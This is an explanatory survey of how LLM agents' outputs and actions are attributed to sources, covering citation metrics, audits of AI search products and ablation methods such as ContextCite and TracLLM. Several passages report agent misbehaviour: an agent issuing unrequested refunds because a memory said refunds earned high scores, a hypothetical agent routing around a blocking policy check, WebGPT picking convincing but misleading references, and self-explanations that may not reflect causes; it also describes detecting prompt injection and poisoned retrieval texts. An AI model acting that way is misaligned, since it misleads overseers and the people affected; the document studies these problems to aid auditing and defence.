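# Data and action attribution in LLM agents: citing sources, giving reasons, and why neither is reliable

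## What it means to attribute an agent's output or action

In research on large language models (LLMs), attribution means identifying what a model's output is based on. If a chatbot answers a medical question, an attribution might be a link to a clinical guideline. If an agent refunds a customer or deletes a file, the output is an action, and an attribution has to identify the instruction, document, message or stored memory behind it. "Behind" could mean that the source prompted the action or that it justifies the action, and a source can do one without the other.

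### From context to action

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in numerical form. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around it draws one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. These probabilities also depend on the context, meaning all the text in the model's input when it produces its next output. Changing the context changes the probabilities, so we can ask which part of the context an output depended on. Training shapes the probabilities too, so sometimes no part of the context mattered much.

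Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program executes the call, appends the result and the model's reasoning to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and the next turn's prompt starts with the whole conversation so far.

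That cannot go on forever, because a model can take in only so many tokens at once. Anthropic describes two common remedies. An agent can write notes to a file outside the context and read them back later, or it can replace the conversation so far with a summary, which is called compaction. Both make attribution harder, because a fact from a document may reach an action through a note or summary long after the document has left the context.

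An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of its instructions, reasoning, tool calls, tool results, memories, and actions. A source is any piece of the context to which someone might attribute an output, from a single sentence to a whole tool result.

Much of the work on citations concerns retrieval-augmented generation, a simpler setup in which a search step fetches relevant passages and puts them in the context before the model answers. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) surveys several such systems. In one of them, ALCE, a search program retrieves the top 100 passages from Wikipedia or a web crawl, a second step narrows them to the few most relevant, and the model answers with those few in its context and an instruction to cite them. Agents can instead fetch material piecemeal, keeping file paths, links or stored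 queries and loading the contents only when a step needs them.

### One cancelled booking

*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) prints the log of a simulated airline agent, one case from its benchmark for tracing actions. A policy clause in the agent's instructions requires it to list the details of any change to the booking database and obtain an explicit "yes" before making the change. A passenger writes that they booked a flight earlier that day by mistake and want a full refund. The agent asks for a user ID and a reservation number, and the passenger supplies both, giving the reservation number as 3RK2T9. When the agent asks for a reason, the passenger repeats that it was a mistake and adds that the booking is only about ten hours old. The agent restates the request, names the reservation and the refund, and asks for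 a "yes". After the passenger says yes, the agent calls the cancellation tool with 3RK2T9 as its argument.

The agent's action has more than one part, and the parts have different explanations. The choice to cancel, rather than refuse or ask something further, depends on the policy clause and the passenger's confirmation, so someone checking whether the airline's rules are being followed needs to see those. The reservation number comes from the message in which the passenger supplied it, and someone investigating why the wrong flight was cancelled needs that message. A method that ranks the whole history by its importance to "the action" will mix the two explanations, and Liu and colleagues criticize earlier work for this.

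Specifying which part of the action to attribute still leaves the attribution incomplete. The clause and the "yes" support the choice to cancel, because anyone who reads them can agree that the agent had permission. This support is a relation between texts, and it would hold even if a random number generator had picked the action.

The clause justifies asking for confirmation, but it may not have caused the model to ask. The model may have learned in training to ask before any cancellation, in which case it would have asked even with the clause deleted. The log cannot show whether this is so, but running the model again without the clause might.

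Suppose the passenger later asks why the booking is gone, and the agent replies that airline policy allowed the cancellation once the passenger had confirmed it. That reply is a self-explanation, the model's own account of its action. The model generates it like any other text, token by token from the context, which now contains the clause, the confirmation and the question. The model could easily write a plausible reason from these, whether or not it matched what caused it to cancel the booking.

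The remaining source of evidence is the record of the run, which shows what the agent had in its context and what it did, in order. Here, the record shows that the agent made no tool call before the cancellation. It never looked up the booking, so it had only the passenger's word for the "ten hours". A correct citation of the confirmation clause would not have revealed this. However, *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that traces list what each step did but not what it relied on, so a reader has to infer the dependencies. Liu and colleagues accept a similar limit for their own annotations, which describe evidence visible in the history but not causes inside the model.

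### Support and cause

Worledge and colleagues named the first two of these relations. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a statement, whether or not the model used them. Contributive attribution identifies sources that caused the model to produce a statement or action, whether or not they support it. Natural language processing researchers had been using "attribution" for citations, while other machine learning researchers used it for tracing an output to influential training examples, and the two literatures had developed mostly separately.

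Worledge and colleagues treat both as one operation with different scoring rules. A function *v*(*z*, *s*) scores each pair of an output span *z* and a candidate source *s*, and the attribution is the set of all pairs whose score reaches a chosen cutoff. In the corroborative case, the function compares content. It returns 1 if the span appears word for word in the source or, in looser versions of the test, if it paraphrases the source or follows logically from it; otherwise it returns 0. The comparison doesn't involve the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model had written it.

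In the contributive case, the function compares the model with a counterfactual version that never had the source. The paper's running example is a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. A source contributed in this sense if the answer without it becomes "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if the answer becomes 3,475,000 meters, which is the same claim.

The main text of that paper reserves "contributive" for training data, where removing a source means training the model again without it. An appendix takes up material in the context, and Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, build a method for that setting. There the counterfactual is far cheaper: leave the source out of the context and compute the probability of the same response again. For a response *R*, a context *C* and a source *s*, the effect of removing *s* is

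log p(*R* | *C*) − log p(*R* | *C* without *s*).

Suppose, using invented numbers for the airline case, that the model gives the cancellation call a probability of 0.9 with the full history and 0.05 without the passenger's "yes". The difference in natural logarithms is about 2.9, which is large. If removing the policy clause lowers the probability only to 0.88, the difference is about 0.02, so the clause contributed almost nothing to the action even though it fully supports it.

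The distinction is useful when the model is wrong. If a model misreads a passage and writes something false, a search of the context for supporting sources may find none. A search for causes should lead to the misread passage, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues note, and a person can then see what went wrong. If the statement came from training instead, a contributive method should attribute it to no part of the context. A reader might reasonably want a cited source both to support the statement and to have influenced it, which is roughly what researchers mean by a faithful citation.

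Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a false memory can cause an agent's action without supporting anything. They propose recording execution provenance, a graph of what an agent read, did and produced and how these items are related. The graph has separate edges for "supports" and "caused", and neither relation implies the other.

### Who needs attribution, and what a wrong one costs

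Readers want to be able to check an answer. A clinician who asks a model about a treatment needs a source that supports the reply. One or two good sources may be enough, and Worledge and colleagues see no need for an exhaustive list in this case. A bad citation wastes the time of readers who check it, but it does more harm to those who don't, because it makes the answer look sound. IBM's *Unexplainable and untraceable actions risk for AI*, an entry in the company's catalogue of AI risks, warns that wrong explanations of agent actions might lead to over-trust.

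Developers usually want to know what caused an agent's action. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that receives a question about a delayed shipment and issues a refund nobody asked for. No error appears in the log, and the customer may well be pleased. The cause is a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high scores. A developer who blames the refund policy will rewrite it and leave the memory in place, so the agent will keep issuing refunds. A partial list of sources is therefore risky for debugging, because it may omit the one that needs fixing.

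Some people need both relations at once. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who has a model draft a rental contract. The lawyer wants sources that confirm the draft complies with local law, and also wants to know whether the model borrowed wording from contracts written for another state or country.

Auditors review an agent's actions after the fact, often because of a complaint. Nian and colleagues imagine a company agent that reads customer records and sends an email on an employee's behalf. A day later, the person who received it complains that it gave away details the agent should have left out. Suppose a policy check had blocked the agent's first draft, and the agent had then changed the text and obtained human approval. If the record omits the blocked attempt, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules throughout or found a way around them. *AI Agent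 Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, sets the goal that auditors be able to reconstruct a single decision from records and treat the agent's own account as a claim to test. Audits are also useful when nothing has gone wrong. Liu and colleagues note that an action can look correct and compliant while its history reveals needless tool use.

The people affected by an agent's action have the least information about its causes. The passenger whose flight is gone, or the customer whose details went out in the email, will often see only the outcome and the explanation the company or its agent gives. If the passenger is told that the cause was a mistyped reservation number, when in fact the agent skipped a check, they end up contesting the wrong thing or giving up. Finding the sources of an agent's action is separate from finding the person or company that owns the agent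 and must answer for it.

### Four views of what attribution should deliver

Researchers and engineers want different things from attribution because they have different needs. Some want citations that let the reader check a claim, so they ask whether the cited source supports it. Others want to identify what caused the output, which requires measuring how much each source influenced the model. Others consider the agent's stated reasoning and explanations useful evidence of why it acted. Still others want sources recorded while the agent runs, so that the links between what it read and what it did are already on record when someone asks.

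## The view that a citation should let the reader check the claim

When a patient asks a model whether two medicines are safe to take together and it answers only "yes", they can either believe it or look it up, in which case the model has saved them no work. If the model also quotes the paragraph of the official leaflet that covers the combination, the patient can check the answer in a minute. On the first of the four views, attribution exists to make this check possible, which requires only corroborative attribution.

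### The case for checkable citations

The leaflet gives the patient a reason to believe the answer, and that reason is just as good if the model guessed. Similarly, a doctor may remember a fact from a lecture, find a paper that confirms it and cite only the paper, and people accept this. Knowing what caused the answer is less useful to the patient, because a paragraph can make the model much more likely to write a sentence without making that sentence true.

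Support is also easier to judge than truth. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) note in *WebGPT* that claims can be technical, subjective or vague, so two people judging whether a claim is true may each need to do their own research. They can follow the same procedure, and will agree more often, if they are asked whether three given passages support the claim. Outsiders can also run this check on commercial products, because it needs no access to the model.

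The weakness of this view is that readers may not check the citations. Nakano and colleagues warned that citations made their system's answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on them too much. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomized field experiment in which Google's AI summaries reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. That figure doesn't cover clicks on the summaries' own citations, but it gives little reason to think that many readers verify what they read. Even if most readers ignore a citation, a journalist or researcher can use it to check the claim on their behalf, and the audits described below depended on this.

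### From WebGPT to ALCE

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to research questions in a text-only browser. It could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote from the current page. The software stored each quote with its page title and domain. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer using the question and the stored quotes. The references were mainly for the raters who compared pairs of answers to train the system and could not research every question themselves. They preferred the best model's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues warned that this training rewards a model for picking references that raters find convincing, even when they misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

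*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., December 2021) proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence *s* meets it if an ordinary listener would affirm "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the cited passage or passages. In the paper's example, the passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and says that his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes, although the listener has to subtract the dates. A chatbot would more likely say "he was 25 years old". The listener must then work out from the conversation who "he" is and when he was 25, and apply the test to that fuller sentence. AIS leaves the quality of *P* to other measures, so a sentence can meet the standard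 by repeating a falsehood from a bad source.

DeepMind's GopherCite followed in 2022 and supported its answers with verbatim quotes, which readers can check faster than whole web pages. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether each answer was plausible and whether its quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Answers passed both tests for 80% of the factual questions and 67% of those that called for explanations. When the system declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. Menick and colleagues say their method does not try to guarantee that a quote shows why the model made the claim.

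Human ratings are expensive and hard to reproduce, so *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations with programs. It contains 3,000 questions from three existing datasets, and its two citation metrics are still widely used.

### How a system produces a citation

The crudest method is to ask a model for its sources without letting it search. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which about half of ChatGPT's answers were at least partly correct, but only 14% of the references it suggested existed. Practical systems therefore search, but differ in when they do it.

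Some systems write the answer first and add citations afterward. The model responds without any documents, a program splits the response into sentences, and a search step finds the closest passage for each sentence and attaches it as the citation. A system called RARR also edits sentences that the retrieved evidence does not support, changing as little else as possible.

Other systems cite while writing, using retrieval-augmented generation. The software numbers the retrieved passages, the model inserts those numbers as it writes its answer, and the software turns them into links. The model generates a citation number the same way it generates any other token, so nothing guarantees that the number refers to the passage that shaped the sentence.

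Gao and colleagues compared the two methods using the ChatGPT of early 2023. On ambiguous factual questions, answers written from memory were nearly as correct as answers written from retrieved passages (scores of 38 and 40 out of 100), but the citations fully supported only 27% of the sentences written from memory, compared with 74% of those written from retrieved passages. On "why" and "how" questions, the answers from memory were more correct (19 against 12), but their citations were again far worse. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that irrelevant passages had distracted the model, while answers from memory were often right but resembled no passage the search had found. This makes it harder to get answers that are both good and checkable, at least with a model of that age.

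The third method is to quote. GopherCite writes a claim, then a document title, then a quotation between special markers. Inside the markers, the software lets the model choose only tokens that continue an exact passage of the document, so it cannot invent a quotation. It can still choose a misleading one. The order of writing matters too, since the probability of the whole output is

p(answer, quote | question, documents) = p(answer | question, documents) × p(quote | answer, question, documents).

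The model picks the quote after it has finished the answer. The quoted passage may have produced the answer, or the model may have looked for a passage that fitted it. WebGPT collected quotes first and then wrote the answer. Some companies now build exact pointers into their products. Anthropic's Citations feature, for example, returns references to specific characters in the source document, according to *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026).

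### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences that their citations fully support. In ALCE, a sentence counts as supported if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, support all of it.

Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentences, alone or together with other citations. ALCE calls a citation irrelevant if it does not support the sentence by itself and the other citations support the sentence without it. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has full support and the citation is not irrelevant. A redundant second source therefore counts if it would be enough by itself. Gao and colleagues allow this because human writers often cite more sources than they need, especially for medical advice.

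Suppose an answer has ten sentences and 12 citations. The cited passages fully support eight of the sentences, so recall is 8/10 = 0.8. The other two sentences have one citation each, and both citations score 0. The eight supported sentences have the remaining ten citations. If one of those ten is irrelevant, the other nine score 1, and precision is 9/12 = 0.75.

A system could score very well on both metrics by copying the top search result and citing it. ALCE guards against this by also scoring answers for fluency and correctness.

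### Who decides what counts as support

ALCE checks whether citations support a sentence using an entailment model, a program trained to predict whether one text implies another. The model returns 1 if the cited passages imply the sentence and 0 if they don't. Gao and colleagues compared its results with human judgments and found that they matched 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision.

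Precision is measured less accurately because the entailment model cannot recognize partial support. Suppose the sentence about Harrison's age cites the passage above and also a record catalogue that gives only the album's release date. A person would say the catalogue partly supports the sentence, but the entailment model returns 0 for the catalogue alone and 1 for the other passage alone, so the catalogue counts as irrelevant.

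Missing context causes other errors. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, note that most automatic checks apply the entailment model to the bare sentence, without first filling in what words like "he" refer to, as AIS does. They propose instead hiding the markers that cite one piece of evidence in a generated fact-check, then asking people which sentences should cite it. If the original citations were accurate, people should put them back where they were. The best model tested, GPT-4, scored about 0.74 out of 1. When Xing and colleagues automated the test, language models matched the human choices better than entailment models did.

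Evaluators have increasingly made the same switch. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) also describes methods that split sentences into single claims before judging them, so that a supported claim and an invented one in the same sentence get separate verdicts.

Any automatic judge becomes less trustworthy once a system optimizes against it. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers per question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On the factual questions that people also rated, automatic recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, but recall as judged by people rose only about half as much, from 74.7% to 79.3%.

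### How accurate current products are

Li and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of four AI search engines in which the references fully supported 51.5% of the generated content. In 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and judged all of them bad at citing news. Xu and colleagues mention another 2025 evaluation in which 50% to 90% of statements from models with web access lacked full support.

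Their own audit is the largest recent one. Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, they sent Google 55,393 trending queries and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared (the generated summaries at the top of the results page). They used one language model to split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They omitted the point for 7.0% of all claims and contradicted it for 2.7%, and the sources conflicted for 1.4%. Two people rechecked 100 of the verdicts and agreed with 98.

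Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports a much worse result for the same product, with citations failing to support about a third of the claims. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, ran the study for the *New York Times* using SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard factual questions. Of 1,609 overviews, 91% gave the right answer, but only 39% were right with every claim supported. On 158 questions that Oumi ran both before and after Google moved to a newer model, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

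Much of the gap between 11% and a third probably comes from the studies' designs. Xu and colleagues accepted support from anywhere in any page the overview cited, while Oumi checked only the fragments that Google's links highlight. Oumi's test is closer to what a reader does when following a link and reading the highlighted text, whereas matching the other test would mean searching every cited page, with a median of eight references per overview. Each study also has its own bias. Xu and colleagues could not read social media or YouTube, the overviews' most-cited site, so some of their "omitted" claims may have had support there. Oumi used its own unreleased judge model, and Webb describes a hand check of only 25 accurate overviews. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Google said Oumi's study has "serious holes" and objected that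 SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble real searches.

Deep research products, which are agents that search many times and write a long report, do even worse. Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models research questions from a pool of 130 and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific facts. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. But the share of citations that passed the fact check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, so a reader who only glances at the linked page will often wrongly conclude that it supports the claim.

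More searching lowered the models' scores on the fact check. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17%, with more than half of the drop coming between 2 and 10 calls, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. The scoring rule may exaggerate the problem, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the citation may not have been meant to cover. But the rule alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap between relevance and support. The models tested are also no longer the newest. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces such errors to individual agents in systems where several agents pass findings along.

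### Supporting the cited source and citing the right one

A report can represent its sources accurately and still cite the wrong ones. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (July 2026), Chaganti measured accuracy and choice of sources separately. Chaganti gave a small model the titles and abstracts of 63 recent research papers, each as a question, and had it write a cited brief for each. The right sources were those the original paper had cited, about 18 on average, and all were in the collection the model could search.

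When the model saw the first 1,500 characters of each retrieved source, the sources it cited supported 58% of the claims that had a citation, and more than half of its sentences had no citation. It cited only 40% of the right sources. For each brief, Chaganti multiplied the support rate by the share of right sources cited, and the average was 0.22. When Chaganti skipped the search and gave the model the right sources directly, support stayed at 58%, so in this setup the support score could not be used to tell whether the model was citing the right papers. Most of the right sources that went uncited were missed by the search, which found only 43% of the right sources. The model cited over 90% of those.

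Chaganti also tried repairing finished briefs by deleting weak claims, rewriting them or moving their citations. In these shorter briefs, support rose from 44% to between 66% and 69%, but the share of right sources cited fell from 39% to 30% or less, a loss that a developer measuring only support would have missed.

The study covers one small model, and a paper's reference list is only a rough guide to what a good answer must cite. The percentages also depend on the judge. Chaganti's main judge gives a probability of support and counts anything at or above 0.5 as supported, which produces the 58% figure. A cutoff of 0.3 would raise that figure to 67%, and a cutoff of 0.7 would lower it to 49%. A second judge agreed with the first on only 75% of individual claims, although the two found nearly the same overall rate of support.

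### When the claim is wrong

One of the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but the cited coverage described a flight that would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A support check catches this error, which is what the reader needs. Google's engineers would want to know where "orbits" came from. The model may have misread "loop around", picked up the word from a page it did not cite, or relied on something it learned in training. A support check cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

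The check also doesn't help when the cited source supports a false claim. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT sometimes quoted unreliable sources when tested on questions that invite common misconceptions. In one case, it answered that it is possible to "make a wish come true by the power of thought". Such a claim counts as fully supported if the cited page says the same thing. The page may have misled the model, or the model may have already tended to agree with the question and searched for a page that did too. To find out whether a model used the document it cites, researchers have to change what the model reads and run it again.

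## The view that attribution should identify what caused the output

Google's engineers could investigate the Artemis error by deleting one page at a time from the model's context and checking whether "orbits" becomes less likely. If the word depended on the page that described a loop around the Moon, the model probably misread that page. If no deletion makes much difference, the model may have picked up the word in training, or two pages may each have been enough to prompt it. People who hold the causal view want attribution to report what the word depended on, and they accept that a page it identifies may not support the claim.

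### The case for testing by removal

Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that a causal attribution is easy to test in principle. If a source led the model to write a statement, removing the source should make the statement less likely, and anyone who can run the model can check this. By contrast, deciding whether a source supports a claim requires a human or automatic judge, and judges disagree. The removal test also works on false statements, while a search for sources that support them may find nothing.

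However, the test measures the probability of the exact words the model wrote. If deleting a passage only makes the model give the moon's diameter in meters instead of kilometers, the passage still gets a high score, although Worledge and colleagues would not count that as a contribution. A high score therefore shows that the source affected the wording, but not necessarily the content.

### How ContextCite works

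The simplest removal method is leave-one-out, which deletes each source separately and scores it by the drop in the log-probability of the response. With 98 sentences in the context, this takes 99 runs of the model, one with the full context and one for each deletion. ContextCite uses fewer runs by deleting many sentences at once and then working out which ones mattered.

A program first splits the context *C* into *d* sentences. It then draws a random list *v* of *d* ones and zeros, where 1 keeps a sentence and 0 deletes it, so each sentence has an even chance of staying. The model reads the shortened context, the question *Q* and the original response *R*. It doesn't write anything new. The program only records how probable the original response now is:

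f(*v*) = p(*R* | *C* ablated by *v*, *Q*).

To attribute one sentence of a longer answer, the program keeps the earlier part of the answer fixed and records the probability of that sentence alone.

The program repeats this for several random lists and converts each probability with the logit function:

g(*v*) = log [ f(*v*) / (1 − f(*v*)) ].

Probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, while logits can take any value, which makes them easier to predict with a sum. The program then fits a linear model,

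ĝ(*v*) = *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_d*v*_d,

and the weight *w*ᵢ becomes the score of sentence *i*.

In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite uses only 32 ablations. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, because infinitely many sets of weights would fit them perfectly. ContextCite uses a method called LASSO, which chooses the weights that minimize

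Σ (g(*v*) − ĝ(*v*))² + λ Σ |*w*ᵢ|.

The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the resulting model, most sentences have no effect.

That is reasonable only if few sentences matter, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sentences whose deletion changed the probability of the statement by a factor of two or more. In both news summaries and question answering, this number was usually small even when the context was long. In the Antarctic example, two sentences had nearly all the influence, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies ContextCite to agent conversations, where the shortage of ablations relative to sentences is milder, with a median of 77 sentences and 64 ablations.

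Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fitted model gives a logit of 2, or a probability of 0.88, when all sentences are present. Removing a sentence with a weight of 3 lowers the logit to −1 and the probability to 0.27. Also removing a sentence with a weight of 1 lowers the logit to −2 and the probability to 0.12. A sentence with a negative weight makes the response less likely. For example, removing only a sentence with a weight of −1 raises the logit to 3 and the probability to 0.95.

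The example also shows why the method doesn't add up probabilities directly. Removing the sentence with weight 3 lowers the probability by 0.61. If removing a second sentence lowered it by another 0.61, the predicted probability would be below zero.

### Two ways to score an attribution method

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two metrics. The top-*k* log-probability drop removes the *k* sources with the highest scores and measures how much less likely the response becomes:

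log p(*R* | *C*, *Q*) − log p(*R* | *C* without the top *k* sources, *Q*).

In the example above, the top-1 drop is log 0.88 − log 0.27, or about 1.2. When two methods are compared, the one whose top sources cause the larger drop has found sources that matter more.

This metric covers only the top few sources, while the linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the scores of all of them. For each new random ablation, it adds up the scores of the remaining sources to get the method's prediction of how likely the response is. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. It equals 1 if the method puts all the ablations in the right order and is near 0 if its order is no better than chance.

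Both metrics use the effect of removal as the ground truth, so they measure how well a method predicts that effect. They cannot be used to check whether removal is the right test of what a model relied on.

### How well it worked, and what for

The 2024 tests covered two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA involves answering questions from a whole Wikipedia article, HotpotQA requires combining facts from several documents, and CNN DailyMail involves summarizing news stories. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative, including leave-one-out, and more ablations sometimes improved it further. By definition, no method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, but leave-one-out needs a run for every sentence and doesn't measure the effect of removing two sentences together.

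The other alternatives required less computation. One added up the model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. This method performed almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but badly on Phi-3-mini, so a developer couldn't trust it on an untested model. Another used gradients, which measure how sensitive the response is to tiny changes in each token's numerical form. A third looked for sentences similar in meaning to the response, without using the model that generated it.

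Cohen-Wang and colleagues then tried three uses. For verification, they gave Llama-3-8B the top-scoring sources for each of its own answers and asked whether the answer was correct. The model distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better this way than when it reread the entire context. This procedure combines the two kinds of attribution because it identifies the sources that caused the answer and then checks whether they support it.

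The second use was pruning the context. The model answered once, ContextCite identified the sources that had affected the answer, and the model answered again with only those sources in its context. Accuracy rose on HotpotQA and on Natural Questions, another question-answering dataset, probably because the full contexts contained a lot of irrelevant text. Pruning this way requires at least 32 extra runs per question.

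ContextCite's third application was detecting poisoned context. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that the model will read, such as a web page. ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, both for handwritten instructions and for program-optimized strings. Text designed to take over a response should be among the easiest causes to find, and a person still has to check whether the flagged sentence is an attack.

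### Making leave-one-out affordable

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) kept leave-one-out as the target and combined several shortcuts to approximate it with less compute on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

- When two contexts begin with the same text, the model's internal results for that text are identical, so the program stores and reuses them. This saves about half the computation in theory and made the method 1.6 times as fast in practice.
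- The program scores whole paragraphs before it scores sentences. With ten paragraphs, it might remove each in turn, keep the two that mattered most, and test individual sentences only in those. A paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- A smaller model from the same family can read the large model's response and produce the scores. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter one, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88.
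- The small model can also just draw up a shortlist, which the large model then scores again.

Together, these shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times faster, so it took less time than generating the response. AttriBoT also approximated leave-one-out better than ContextCite with similar compute. That comparison favors AttriBoT, because ContextCite is fitted on contexts with about half of the sentences missing and isn't designed to estimate the effect of a single deletion from the full text.

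Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, asked how few evaluations could ever be enough. They give each piece of the context a dial that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (masked), and calculate how the log-probability responds when all the dials move in random directions at once. From these calculations they can estimate every leave-one-out score to within an error proportional to ε, using a number of evaluations that grows as

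√log(1/ε) / ε.

This expression doesn't include the context's length, so beyond a certain length, a longer context needs no more evaluations. They also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do fundamentally better. However, each evaluation involves more work than an ordinary run. The guarantee also requires "stability", meaning that the higher-order terms in a Taylor expansion of the log-probability shrink quickly.

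There is little evidence so far that real models are stable. Liaw and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B on a single prompt with 12 short news items, one of which reported that a new coating turns blue when heated. They scored that item exactly and set it aside. For the other 11, the terms shrank over the four orders they estimated. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that deleting each of the 12 items might have been faster.

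### Searching long contexts

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) is designed to trace attacks through documents that average more than 10,000 words. The paper cites the Reddit joke that led Google's AI Overviews to suggest adding glue to pizza sauce, and aims to find such texts among hundreds of passages.

To find the *K* most influential passages, TracLLM divides the context into at most 2*K* groups, scores each group, keeps the best *K*, splits those in half and repeats until each group is a single passage. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of passages.

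Scoring a group is hard because an answer can depend on several passages in combination. Suppose one passage states that Alice is taller than Bob, another that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie. Neither passage alone makes that answer likely. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, handle this by adding the passages in many random orders and averaging how much each one raises the answer's probability when added. The passage about Bob and Charlie contributes a lot if the other is already there and little if it isn't, so the average understates its importance. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest gains, for example the top 20%. It also runs several scoring methods and keeps each passage's highest score.

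The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. In the MuSiQue test, the researchers inserted a malicious instruction five times at random places in a long document. In the Natural Questions test, they added five texts containing false information to a database that the model searched. Precision is the share of the passages identified by a method that were malicious.

| Method | Precision, injected instructions (MuSiQue) | Seconds per output | Precision, false texts (Natural Questions) | Seconds per output |
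|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite | 0.22 | 2 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

Leave-one-out fails here because deleting one copy of an instruction leaves the others in place. ContextCite's 0.72 is well below the 95% in its own paper, but this task has longer documents and several copies to find instead of one.

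The "each passage alone" method gives the model one passage at a time and records how likely the response is. It equals TracLLM on the injected instructions with about a hundredth of the computation, because each planted text could produce the wrong answer by itself. It would do badly on a case like Alice and Charlie, so the tests in the table reveal little about the benefit of TracLLM's extra computation.

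Most of these methods need the probability of a given response, which the provider of a closed model may not reveal. In that case, TracLLM can instead measure how much the wording of the model's new output overlaps with that of the original.

### Learning which attention to trust

All the methods so far rerun the model for every new response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) moves most of that work into a one-time training step. Its method, AT2, uses attention weights again, although averaging them had been unreliable.

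A model computes attention in many units called heads, which are arranged in layers and serve different functions. For example, when Phi-3.5-mini reads a football report and answers that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards, one head attends strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of his three field goals. Other heads attend to unrelated words, so averaging attention across all the heads makes the useful head's pattern hard to see.

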